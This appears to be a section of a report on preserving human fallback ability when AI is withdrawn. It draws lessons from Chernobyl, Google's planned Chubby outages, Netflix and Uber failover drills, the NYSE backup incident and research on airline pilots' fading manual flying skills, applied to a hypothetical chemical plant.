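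The operators had also blocked a protection that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. At 01:23:04 they cut off the steam and the turbine began to slow. For about half a minute, nothing required them to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Within three seconds instruments registered a rapid rise in power, six seconds later a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst, and the reactor was destroyed.

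### The reactor and the people running it

The shutdown button, meant to make the reactor safe, probably set off the explosion. Each control rod had a section of graphite below its absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully. Meanwhile, the extra heat turned more water to steam, which absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so the power rose further. The IAEA group called the rod effect "probably a decisive contributory factor", but accepted that nobody knew for certain what started the surge.

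Engineers found the rod fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer's organisation told other plants about it and said it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never imposed the restriction. One of the Soviet investigations concluded that the reactor could have reached a similar state without any test. After an automatic cut from full power, it could have become dangerous within about an hour, and shutting it down might then have had the same result.

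In 1986 the Soviet delegation blamed the operators almost entirely, and the IAEA group largely accepted its account. INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges. No rule forbade running below 700 MW. The chief engineer had authority to approve isolating the emergency cooling, and the group believed doing so had no effect on the accident. Blocking the turbine protection followed normal procedure at low power. If the operators had left it on, the automatic shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor half a minute earlier.

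Other criticisms of the operators stood. They had the equivalent of only 8 control rods in the core, when the minimum was 15. They probably did not know this, because the equipment that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They thought the minimum was there to keep power evenly spread and did not realise that it affected whether the reactor could shut down safely. The group criticised the operators most harshly for changing the test on the spot, although they knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended.

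The test's planners share the blame. Anatoly Dyatlov, who oversaw the test, defended the programme in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that its safety section looked blank only because the programme listed the precautions under preparatory work. The Soviet commission found nothing wrong with the basic idea, but it said the planners did not understand how the reactor would behave under the test conditions. They had treated the test as an electrical one, and the rules did not require them to get approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, though nobody had done the studies needed to confirm this.

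### What a live test needs

A live test needs written conditions for aborting it, and they must apply while the test can still be stopped safely. A rule to cancel the test if power fell well below 700 MW would have applied at 00:28, but it would have helped only if it had also stopped the operators from pulling out rods to raise the power again. The Soviet commission suspected that by about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core. At the chemical plant, managers should set the temperature and pressure limits for a manual trial well inside the range from which operators can still recover, and let anyone on the shift stop the trial. If the plan changes, the trial should also stop until someone independent has reviewed the new version.

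Chernobyl is weaker evidence for leaving protections on than its reputation suggests, because disabling them did not cause the explosion. But the reactor spent about 11 hours without emergency cooling, mostly waiting for a postponed test, and a burst pipe during that time could have been disastrous. If a test requires switching off a protection, operators should do so at the last moment and switch it back on as soon as the test is delayed.

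Staff also need a briefing from people who understand the equipment. The Chernobyl operators had little or no experience controlling a reactor in that condition, and nobody had explained to them that withdrawing so many rods could make a shutdown dangerous. At the chemical plant, the engineers who know the column should review the trial and brief the crew, as well as the next crew if the trial slips into another shift. Managers should also make the trial easy to cancel. The Soviet delegation said that the Chernobyl operators felt extreme pressure to finish that night because their next chance was a year away. They would have had less reason to press on if Chernobyl had already arranged a second date a few weeks later.

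## Data centres: planned outages, failovers and deliberate faults

Google's engineers deliberately shut down Chubby, an internal service, in any quarter when it had not failed enough by accident. Chubby was so reliable that other teams had come to depend on it unsafely. This is the closest precedent for a planned withdrawal of AI, because the aim was to limit dependence on a system that worked very well. The engineers had a chance to do this every quarter, whereas the Chernobyl operators believed they would have to wait a year for another chance to run their test.

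### Google's planned outages

Chubby is Google's lock service. When programs on many machines have to agree which of them is in charge, Chubby gives one of them a "lock". It also stores small files, and Google's programs came to use it mostly as a directory for finding one another. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Google's early description, mentions 90,000 programs connected to one Chubby server at once. Each installation was called a cell, and most cells covered a single data centre. A global cell kept five copies of its data in widely separated parts of the world and was almost always up.

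The ordinary cells gave their users regular practice at coping with failure. In a sample of 700 cell-days, engineers recorded 61 outages, about one per cell every 11 or 12 days. All but nine lasted less than 30 seconds, and most applications kept working through them. The global cell failed so rarely that developers began to build services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

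Google first tried gentler remedies. Staff reviewed each team's plans for using Chubby, wrote software libraries that shielded programs from its outages, and reviewed each outage afterwards to find programs that had handled it badly. But teams often could not predict how their services would grow. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines started recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master server. This multiplied the effect of a single failure by a hundred, both in time and in the number of machines affected.

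The planned outages rely on a service level objective, a target for some measurable quality of a service, such as being available 99.9% of the time. Google's *Embracing Risk* says the company usually sets availability targets by the quarter. A 99.9% target allows about 130 minutes of failure in a 90-day quarter. This allowance is called the error budget. Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, explained the Chubby rule in the company's book on running reliable services. If real failures have not used up the global cell's allowance, engineers cause an outage that uses up the rest.

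A service that does better than its target may need planned outages because, as Google's *Service Level Objectives* puts it, "users build on the reality of what you offer", whatever the published target is. Suppose a service with a 99.9% target is down for only five minutes a quarter. Another team builds on it and promises its own customers 99.99%, which allows 13 minutes a quarter. After two years without trouble, the first service is down for an hour. That is well within its own target, but it uses up more than a year's allowance for the second team.

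*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule of thumb that anything a service can't work without should be about ten times as reliable as the service itself. The second team broke this rule but had no reason to notice while the first service was beating its target. A planned outage exposes the mistake soon after a team makes it, while the people who built the new service still remember how it works.

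Google did something similar with a set of test servers that let outside users reach experimental services. The support team had 48 hours to start repairing these servers if they broke, but some of the experiments had become important, and a few hours of downtime caused widespread alarm. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes the quarterly exercise that followed. The owners of the servers send out a warning, then block every service except those on a short exempt list for several hours, lifting the block at once if it causes a major problem. Afterwards they get a list of the services that should not have been there and help move each one somewhere more suitable.

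Announcing the outages in advance makes them less informative, as it does with black-start tests, because a team can move its service elsewhere for the afternoon and bring it back the next day. An office warned that it would lose its AI assistant for an afternoon could likewise save the hard work for the next morning. Google's engineers don't say how many bad dependencies these outages revealed or how much trouble they caused, so the case shows that a large company can run them routinely but not how well they work.

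### Breaking things as an experiment

Chaos engineering means deliberately breaking part of a live system to find out whether the rest keeps working. Netflix did much to develop the practice. Its first tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines, each of which is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The tool runs only in working hours, so that engineers are there to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, report that every engineer at Netflix came to design services that could survive the loss of a machine, because any machine might be shut down on any weekday.

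Later experiments were more like clinical trials. Netflix has a bookmark service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should still be able to start a video, but only from the beginning. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company's software would test this. The software picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% as a control group. It gives each group its own small set of servers, so that a slowdown in the experiment doesn't spread to everyone else. For the experimental group only, every request to the bookmark service returns an error. The software then compares how many people in each group manage to start a video.

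The same design would suit a trial of manual control at the chemical plant.

| Part of the experiment | Netflix | The chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state, a measure of normal working | Videos started per second | Purity of the column's product |
| Hypothesis | Viewers can start videos without bookmarks | Operators can keep the product pure without the AI |
| Injected fault | Requests to the bookmark service fail | The supervisor switches the AI off |
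| Limit on damage | 1% of users, and at most 5% of a region's traffic across all experiments | One column, for one shift |
| Stop rule | The software ends the experiment if too many viewers are affected | The AI resumes if temperature or pressure nears a set limit |

Netflix also ran these experiments only between 9 and 5 on weekdays, and never while it was moving traffic out of a region that was having problems. The experiments revealed several faults that would have been hard to spot from the design alone. Some services turned out to matter more to the business than their owners had intended. In another case, engineers added a delay of about 0.9 seconds to one service. The program calling that service was set to wait too long for each answer, so all its workers were soon stuck waiting, and the program stopped calling the service for a while. Engineers fixed this by shortening the wait.

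An experiment tests only the fault that someone thought to inject. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, all of that service's machines disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them, a fault the experiment had not simulated.

A failure that affects few users is also easy to miss. Suppose the experimental and control groups each start about 10,000 videos, and one brand of television, used by 0.1% of viewers, stops working. The experimental group loses about ten starts. Chance would make the two groups differ by 100 or more about half the time, so nobody would notice the loss. Counting errors instead can help, but a single faulty device that keeps retrying can produce a very large number of them. For this reason, Netflix had to make its automatic stop much less sensitive to errors.

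Few teams volunteered to use the system, so the central team generated experiments automatically. Its software skipped any that looked likely to harm customers, including those on services with no fallback. This was sensible, but it meant the automatic programme mainly tested the services that were already best prepared. Caution may be common elsewhere too. A review of chaos engineering practice, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), found surprisingly few sources that discussed experiments on live systems, although running such experiments is one of the method's main principles.

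*ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models to automate this whole cycle, including the choice of steady state. An organisation testing how well it works without AI would need another way to judge the result.

### Evacuating a whole region

In winter 2012, a fault in Amazon's cloud service cut off Netflix's servers in the eastern United States for seven hours. Netflix then spread its service over three of Amazon's regions and reserved enough capacity to evacuate any one of them. An evacuation took about 45 minutes at best, about 35 of them spent starting enough servers in the other two regions. Ramanujam (2018), in *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat*, explains how his team shortened this. Netflix was already paying for the reserved capacity, so the engineers used part of it to keep a started copy of each service on standby. Adding these copies to the live system takes about four minutes,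 and the whole evacuation takes seven.

Netflix rehearsed evacuating an Amazon region about once a month, in exercises it called Chaos Kong. It cannot switch off one of Amazon's regions, so it moves the traffic out as if the region had failed. This makes the drill easier than a real disaster in at least one respect. Some viewers' devices keep using the old address for a while, and servers in the evacuated region forward their requests to the new one, which those servers might be unable to do in a real disaster.

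Regular practice also changed how people felt about evacuating. Blohowiak (2018) recalls in *Availability, Latency, and Cost* that a failover used to require everyone's help and involve vice-presidents, but had become a routine that usually ended with a short "all is well" email. Lynch (2025) reports in *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* that by 2025 Netflix had four active regions and was using partial or complete failovers to handle surges in demand. An engineer who uses failovers on busy evenings is unlikely to hesitate to use one in an emergency. These accounts are the best sign so far that practice can build willingness as well as skill, although they come from Netflix's own staff.

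### Recovery drills at Google and Meta

*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, advises companies to test both whether they can survive a fault and whether they can restart after a complete shutdown, since these are different abilities. It also suggests talking through disasters round a table. Two of Google's own outages show the need for this preparation. In 2016, YouTube went down worldwide for fifteen minutes. Engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding some of the load, and it set off a chain of further failures. Google has tested its recovery procedures more thoroughly since then. In 2017, a fault logged about 350 million users out of their accounts. The teams handling it had planned to coordinate through Google's own chat and video services, which depended on the same accounts. Google took about 12 hours to recover fully.

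Meta, Facebook's parent company, has run a disaster-recovery programme since Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In its drain exercises, engineers direct all user traffic away from a data centre, as they would have to if it lost power. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which this practice helped. Meta uses a program called a scheduler to start and stop other programs in a data centre. The scheduler kept its records in a database, and Meta had mistakenly set the scheduler to run that database. A faulty update then made the scheduler stop programs that should have kept running, including the database. Without the database, the scheduler stopped too. Engineers couldn't undo the update in the usual way, because that also required the scheduler.

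Meta releases updates in stages, so this one had reached only one data centre. Engineers quickly moved traffic away from that centre, and most users noticed only a short outage. The engineers then restarted the scheduler with Belljar, a set of tools that can run programs when no scheduler is working. Meta has software that looks for circular dependencies like this one, but this had not prevented the mistake.

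Automatic checks continuously test whether Meta's recovery tools work, but not whether on-call engineers know how to use them. Major outages are so uncommon that engineers rarely use the tools. The company therefore made regular team drills with Belljar mandatory.

### The failure that Facebook had not rehearsed

Facebook's storm drills helped it recover from the October 2021 outage, but they had always left the backbone network running. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the backbone's capacity. When the backbone went down, Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where on the internet to find its sites, could no longer reach its data centres. According to Communications of the ACM, the name servers then withdrew the routes that other computers used to reach them. They still worked, but nobody outside Facebook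 could reach them.

If only one site loses its connection, withdrawing its routes helps, because users then go to another site. When all of Facebook's sites withdrew their routes at once, Facebook disappeared from the internet. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* reports that the company also lost its out-of-band access, a separate way into the equipment for emergencies, so staff had to make repairs on site. BTW Media cautions that the most detailed account is Facebook's own, not an independent investigation.

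Facebook could have tested the part of its recovery that later went badly by moving users away from a single site, cutting that site off, and checking whether engineers could still get through the doors and log in. It could hardly have cut its real backbone as a rehearsal, since that would have caused the outage it wanted to avoid. The managers of an organisation that uses one AI model everywhere could run the same kind of single-site test in one office by blocking every tool that depends on the model, including those the staff would use to organise the manual work.

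### The backup that disrupted the New York Stock Exchange

A standby system can also cause trouble by staying on too long. On the evening of 23 January 2023, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched on its backup trading system during planned maintenance. The backup was still on the next morning, which led NYSE to skip the opening auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. An opening auction collects buy and sell orders and sets the first price of the day. *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the events. NYSE settled without admitting or denying the findings.

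When the maintenance ended, staff meant to shut down the backup, but they sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off. An automatic health check on the backup had failed at about 11 p.m., both because the hardware work was incomplete and because the backup was still running. Staff knew only about the unfinished work, and they marked the check as resolved without investigating it fully or telling a supervisor.

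The primary system started at 12:19 a.m., so both systems were running. At 1:01 a.m. they began competing to connect to the feed that combines prices from all the exchanges. The backup connected first for the 2,824 securities and sent a quote for each with a price of zero and a quantity of zero. These quotes were left over from the maintenance, and a proper shutdown would have discarded them. Another NYSE system read them from the feed and recorded that the securities had already been quoted that day. The primary system treated such a record as evidence that the opening auction had already happened.

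Staff noticed both systems were running, shut down the backup at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the primary. The restart wiped the false records, but the other NYSE system still held a copy and sent them back at about 2:20. By 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had fixed everything. At 9:30 the primary system skipped the 2,824 auctions and went straight to ordinary trading. Some first trades were so far from prevailing prices that they triggered automatic trading pauses in 84 securities, and the exchange's failures led to thousands of cancelled trades.

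At 9:48, NYSE told its members "STATUS: NORMAL". Staff were monitoring whether each security was open for trading, which it was, but had no procedure for checking whether its auction had taken place. At about 10:09, while investigating the pauses, they discovered that auctions had been missed. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined US$9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026) reports that NYSE agreed in March 2026 to pay a $9 million fine.

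The disruption came from the return to the primary system, a stage that is easy to leave out of a drill. The managers of the chemical plant would face a similar risk when they switched the AI back on after a manual shift. If its records still showed the previous day's valve settings, it might adjust the column for conditions that no longer existed. A drill should therefore continue until the normal system is back in control and someone has checked the product itself, because a status light could mislead the managers, as NYSE's did.

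### How often failovers go wrong

Companies publish little about how often their failovers fail. The best recent evidence comes from Uber, which runs its ride and delivery services from two regions. In *Uber's Failover Architecture*, Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues (2026) report that the company's regional failovers fell from 25 in 2020 to 13 in 2023, but they don't say how many went badly. They describe in detail one real failover, which began at 8:15 a.m. on 26 January 2026 and lasted about 17 hours. The extra computing capacity was ready within about eight minutes, and availability stayed at 99.97%.

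That figure covers core trips in Uber's 100 largest cities. It leaves out the less important services that Uber deliberately stopped to make room. Uber restored some of these within an hour and others only at the end. The engineers who presented the failover had also built the system and chosen which failover to present.

The company had prepared with 43 drills on the live system and more than 70 on a separate test copy. According to the slides by Bansal and colleagues, none of the live drills caused a stability incident. This is encouraging, but a procedure that caused trouble once in every 15 uses would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 43 drills. The live drills were worth running because they exposed problems that broad testing elsewhere had missed, such as drivers taking longer to respond at certain airports.

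Uber had a problem similar to Chubby's. For years it kept enough computers in each region to run everything, which protected it from some failures but also hid how much its most important services relied on minor ones. Each week about half of its 62 trillion internal requests went from a more important service to a less important one. When Uber decided to let the minor services stop during a failover, it first had to find every important service that would fail without them. Its software found 4,155 of these unsafe dependencies.

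### Why these tests are cheap

Data centres can run frequent tests partly because they already keep spare capacity. A company that splits traffic equally between two regions, and wants to survive the loss of either, needs each region to be able to handle twice its normal load. With three regions the figure is 1.5 times, and with four it is about 1.33. Once the company has paid for this capacity, a drill mostly uses machines that would otherwise sit idle.

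Spare capacity can be very expensive. Uber's duplicate system used about four million processor cores, and it needed the full reserve for less than 20 hours a year. Uber has saved about a million cores by running minor services on the spare machines and evicting those services in an emergency. This took about 50 platform engineers and work from every product team. Netflix built its failover software with three engineers and its tools for automated experiments with between one and four.

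The tests are also quick to reverse. Google can lift its block on the test servers at once, and Netflix can end an experiment by sending the affected users back to the normal servers. A viewer whose video fails to start can press play again. Trades at the wrong price are harder to undo, which is one reason an exchange has to be more careful with live tests than a video service.

Automatic measurement reduces the work further, because nobody has to watch each test. Whenever Uber's engineers update one of its more important services, the new version first goes to a small zone that handles 2% of a region's traffic. Software there blocks all the minor services for five minutes and withdraws the update if the important service stops working properly. Uber checks about 8,000 updates a week this way, and in one 45-day period it caught three that had introduced an unsafe dependency. A check that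 needs so little work can run after every change and find new faults quickly.

An organisation that relies on people as its fallback for AI has fewer of these advantages. Netflix can copy a program onto a waiting server in minutes, but an organisation can't produce another experienced operator that quickly. Results may also take longer to appear. The chemical plant could measure the purity of its product within hours of switching off the AI, whereas a law firm that reviewed contracts by hand for a week might not learn what its staff had missed until a client ended up in court.

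## Airliners: required practice at flying by hand

Airline pilots are the fallback for automated systems that do most of the flying. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimate that pilots use these systems 90% of the time in flight. Because the pilots are on board anyway, airlines don't have to pay for a reserve of idle staff, but they do have to keep pilots from losing skills they seldom use. There is now a similar worry about doctors who work with AI. Researchers have tested airline pilots in simulators with the automation off, and regulators have spent more than a decade deciding how much practice at flying by hand to require.

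### What the automation takes over

An autopilot moves the controls to hold a chosen height and heading, and an autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. A flight director calculates which way the pilot should steer and shows this on the main display, so a pilot can fly by hand and still be following a computer. The flight-management computer does most of the navigation. Pilots enter the route before departure, and the computer then tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from each point on the route to the next. On some airliners, another system monitors the instruments and engines, reports faults and displays recommended responses.

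Pilots who take all this back have to control the aircraft by hand and keep scanning the instruments for drift in speed, height or direction. They also have to keep track of where they are, remember what comes next, and decide which instrument to believe when two disagree. Switching off only the autopilot gives them practice at hand control but little at scanning, because the flight director still turns the instrument readings into steering cues. They get even less practice at navigation. Operators at the chemical plant would have the same problem if they turned the valves themselves but copied the settings from the AI's screen.

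### Which skills fade

Early research on forgetting dealt with people who had stopped practising. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had retained their hand control and scanning well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a similar result from 1972 for people controlling a simulated spacecraft. Their continuous control declined only moderately over three months, but they performed procedures much worse after one month.

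Today's airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but mostly watch the automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, with different amounts of automation. They also navigated by radio beacons instead of the flight-management computer. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the fault warnings and made some instruments show false readings.

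| Task | Failures |
|---|---|
| Holding speed on arrival, full automation | 4 of 48 |
| Holding speed on arrival, no autopilot or flight director | 7 of 48 |
| Holding speed in a missed approach, flight director on | 2 of 32 |
| Holding speed in a missed approach, no autopilot or flight director | 12 of 32 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing, using radio beacons | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards, using radio beacons | 6 of 16 |
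| Diagnosing a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |
| Avoiding a stall warning when every airspeed reading was false | 15 of 16 |

Basic control held up fairly well until the missed approach, when the pilots had a lot to do at once. Navigation was worse, and only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots lost track of the flight, though nearly all of them tuned the beacons correctly and so had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Four read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it.

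The airspeed failure produced the most worrying result. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong and 15 worked out what it was, but 15 still slowed down until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.) Half of them set off the warning at least four times, and one pilot set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

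Roughly every two minutes during the flights, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With full automation, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. One explanation is that pilots keep their mental skills by closely following what the computer is doing, but a study of 16 pilots is too small to rule out others.

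Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they did not measure decline directly. They inferred it from a survey in which all 16 pilots said they had once had considerable training with radio beacons and none said they still practised. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long the skill took to fade.

### Recent practice against long experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline to see whether skill depended mainly on experience. If it did, an airline could rely on its senior captains. Each pilot flew a simulated approach in cloud with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then had to abandon the landing. An examiner judged 22% of them notably weak, though still tolerable. All of them had just passed their annual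 licence check in the same simulator.

Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation). Those who had spent more of their careers on less automated aircraft moved the controls more smoothly but did not hold their speed or path any better.

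Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long-term experience, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The thesis applied a looser statistical test to recent practice than to career experience. Under the stricter test, recent practice is linked to five measures of performance and career experience to six. The link between recent practice and steady speed still holds, and it matters because poor speed control is common in accidents involving manual flying. However, pilots largely choose how often to fly by hand, and the best ones may do it more.

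Two German-led studies avoided that problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. The earlier one, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The airline assigned almost all of them to the study at random instead of asking for volunteers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but had made only 3.4 landings each in the past 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. When the autopilot failed on approach, seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for keeping a licence.

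The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) separated some of these factors by testing 126 pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how accurately they flew, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Some pilots may have taken part in both studies, so the second is not entirely independent support for the first.

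These findings seem to clash with the 747 experiment, in which hand control was mostly intact and recent practice made no significant difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in measurement. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the German researchers set the limit at one mark from the centre and also measured smaller errors. A pilot could therefore be noticeably rusty by the German standard and still pass the American one. Only two of the 747 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from that kind of practice.

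A study published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010 had a harsher result. Thirty experienced American airline pilots flew using only basic instruments, and their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, depending on the manoeuvre, but the FAA's standard required a 4. Yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have overestimated how much they practised, or they may usually have had a flight director showing them where to steer.

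### How often to practise

The formula for testing standby generators doesn't suit a skill that fades gradually. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, uses an exponential curve instead. If a pilot starts with skill R(0) and does not practise for time t, the remaining skill is:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of forgetting. To keep a pilot's skill above 80% of its starting level, the airline can allow at most ln(1.25)/λ between practice sessions. A pilot who loses 30% in four months has a λ of about 0.089 per month, so the longest gap is two and a half months.

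Leonidov credits the 30% figure to Casner and colleagues, but they reported no such decline, so the two-and-a-half-month interval is only an illustration. To find the real interval, an airline would have to test the same pilots repeatedly and measure control and navigation separately, because these skills fade at different rates. A single schedule based on how well pilots hold altitude would probably leave too much time between navigation exercises.

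*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, which reports FAA-related work that ended in September 2024, looked at longer gaps in flying. It compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. It found that knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact seemed especially vulnerable, as did the ability to collect information, put it together and make estimates. Planning and communication held up better. The groups were very small, and time away did not explain all the differences, but a pilot returning to work may need practice with the automation as well as without it. Similarly, if an organisation withdraws an AI system for a year, its staff might need practice using the system when it is switched back on.

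Some loss of skill may be acceptable if there is time to relearn. Gawron cites a 1972 review which found that people usually regained their former level in fewer than half the practice runs they had first needed. Quick relearning would help an office that could spend two weeks retraining before it took work back from an AI, but not a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected.

Practice flights may also be a poor substitute for doing the job. A 1967 study of American military pilots found that those who flew only to stay proficient had more weaknesses than those with regular flying duties. The problem was worse among those who had done this for two years or more. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about relying on occasional drills to preserve a skill people once used every day.

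### What airlines must do and what regulators encourage

American rules require an airline pilot to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, in the aircraft type or an approved simulator. A pilot can meet that requirement and still do very little hand flying in between. The other rules put most compulsory practice in simulators and largely let the airline decide on manual flying with passengers on board.

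| Measure | Status | Manual flying covered |
|---|---|---|
| US recent-experience rule | Required | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
| US training rule of 2013 | Required from 2019 | Simulator training in arrivals and departures by hand, slow flight, false airspeed readings, and recovery from stalls, upsets and bounced landings |
| FAA safety alert of 2013 | Encouraged | More manual flying in training and in service |
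| FAA guidance of 2022 | Encouraged | Suitable occasions for manual flying in normal service |
| European bulletin of 2025 | Encouraged | Manual flying in training and, when feasible, in service |

In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA advises that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and that each airline's policy should identify opportunities to practise in normal service. The guidance is not legally binding. Leonidov notes that current rules do not specifically require regular manual practice between annual checks.

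The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should practise, taking into account the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. This caution is reasonable because automation has made flying safer overall, and a pilot who switches it off in crowded airspace takes on extra work, with passengers aboard, to prepare for a future emergency. Some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

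Because so much is voluntary, the regulator needs a way to find out whether pilots are practising. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had none. The FAA could not tell the auditors how often pilots flew by hand, or whether its 2013 advice had changed anything. Nobody had checked the 90% estimate against industry-wide data, and only two of the nine randomly selected American airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

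Training records were little help in judging how well pilots could fly by hand. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend doing it. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the Office of Inspector General that most candidates turned the autopilot on "as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes. An airline could therefore have a perfect pass rate and still not know whether its pilots could manage without the autopilot.

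An airline could also easily follow the advice on paper while its pilots got little practice. Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual training. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule, but the auditors kept the recommendation open because the agency had not explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

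### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

In a more recent survey of just over 20 airlines, about 30% admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, describes the survey, which was conducted by the consultancy International Development of Technology. The consultancy's president, Sunjoo Advani, also described data from one airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This did not necessarily lead to bad landings, so an airline that looked only at landings could miss it.

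Respondents also described pilots who avoided practice because the flight-data monitoring that airlines use to find unsafe flying might flag their errors. A pilot who is out of practice will fly less precisely than the autopilot, and may not want the attention. Less experienced pilots reportedly practised the least, although they had the most to gain. The survey was small and the article reports comments without counting them, so we can't tell how common this fear is.

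An organisation that keeps AI logs could easily create the same incentive. If managers at the chemical plant compared every manual shift with the AI's best results, operators would learn to leave the AI on. EASA recommends that airlines use flight data to watch for patterns of deviation and adjust their policy. That seems a better use of the records than singling out a pilot for one untidy approach, though managers would still need to act on dangerous errors.

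### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot and automatic engine control disconnected, and one of the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. He pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and mostly kept pulling back when he needed to push forward. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never realised that the aircraft had stalled. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

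Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent sign of poor manual flying skills, but it was also a failure of diagnosis. Better manual control might have kept the aircraft level in the first few seconds, and that could have been enough to prevent the crash. Once the aircraft had stalled, though, manual skill was of little use to a pilot who did not know what it was doing. Most of the 747 pilots did better. When false speed readings led them into a stall warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose the first time it sounded, though only five added power. But they were in a simulator experiment and had reason to expect trouble.

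A pilot who disconnects the autopilot on a clear afternoon chooses the moment, trusts the instruments and can switch the autopilot back on. This gives the pilot practice at flying by hand and scanning the instruments, which should leave more attention free in an emergency. But it gives no practice at working out why the autopilot has disconnected unexpectedly, or at doing so while alarms are sounding and the other pilot is equally confused.

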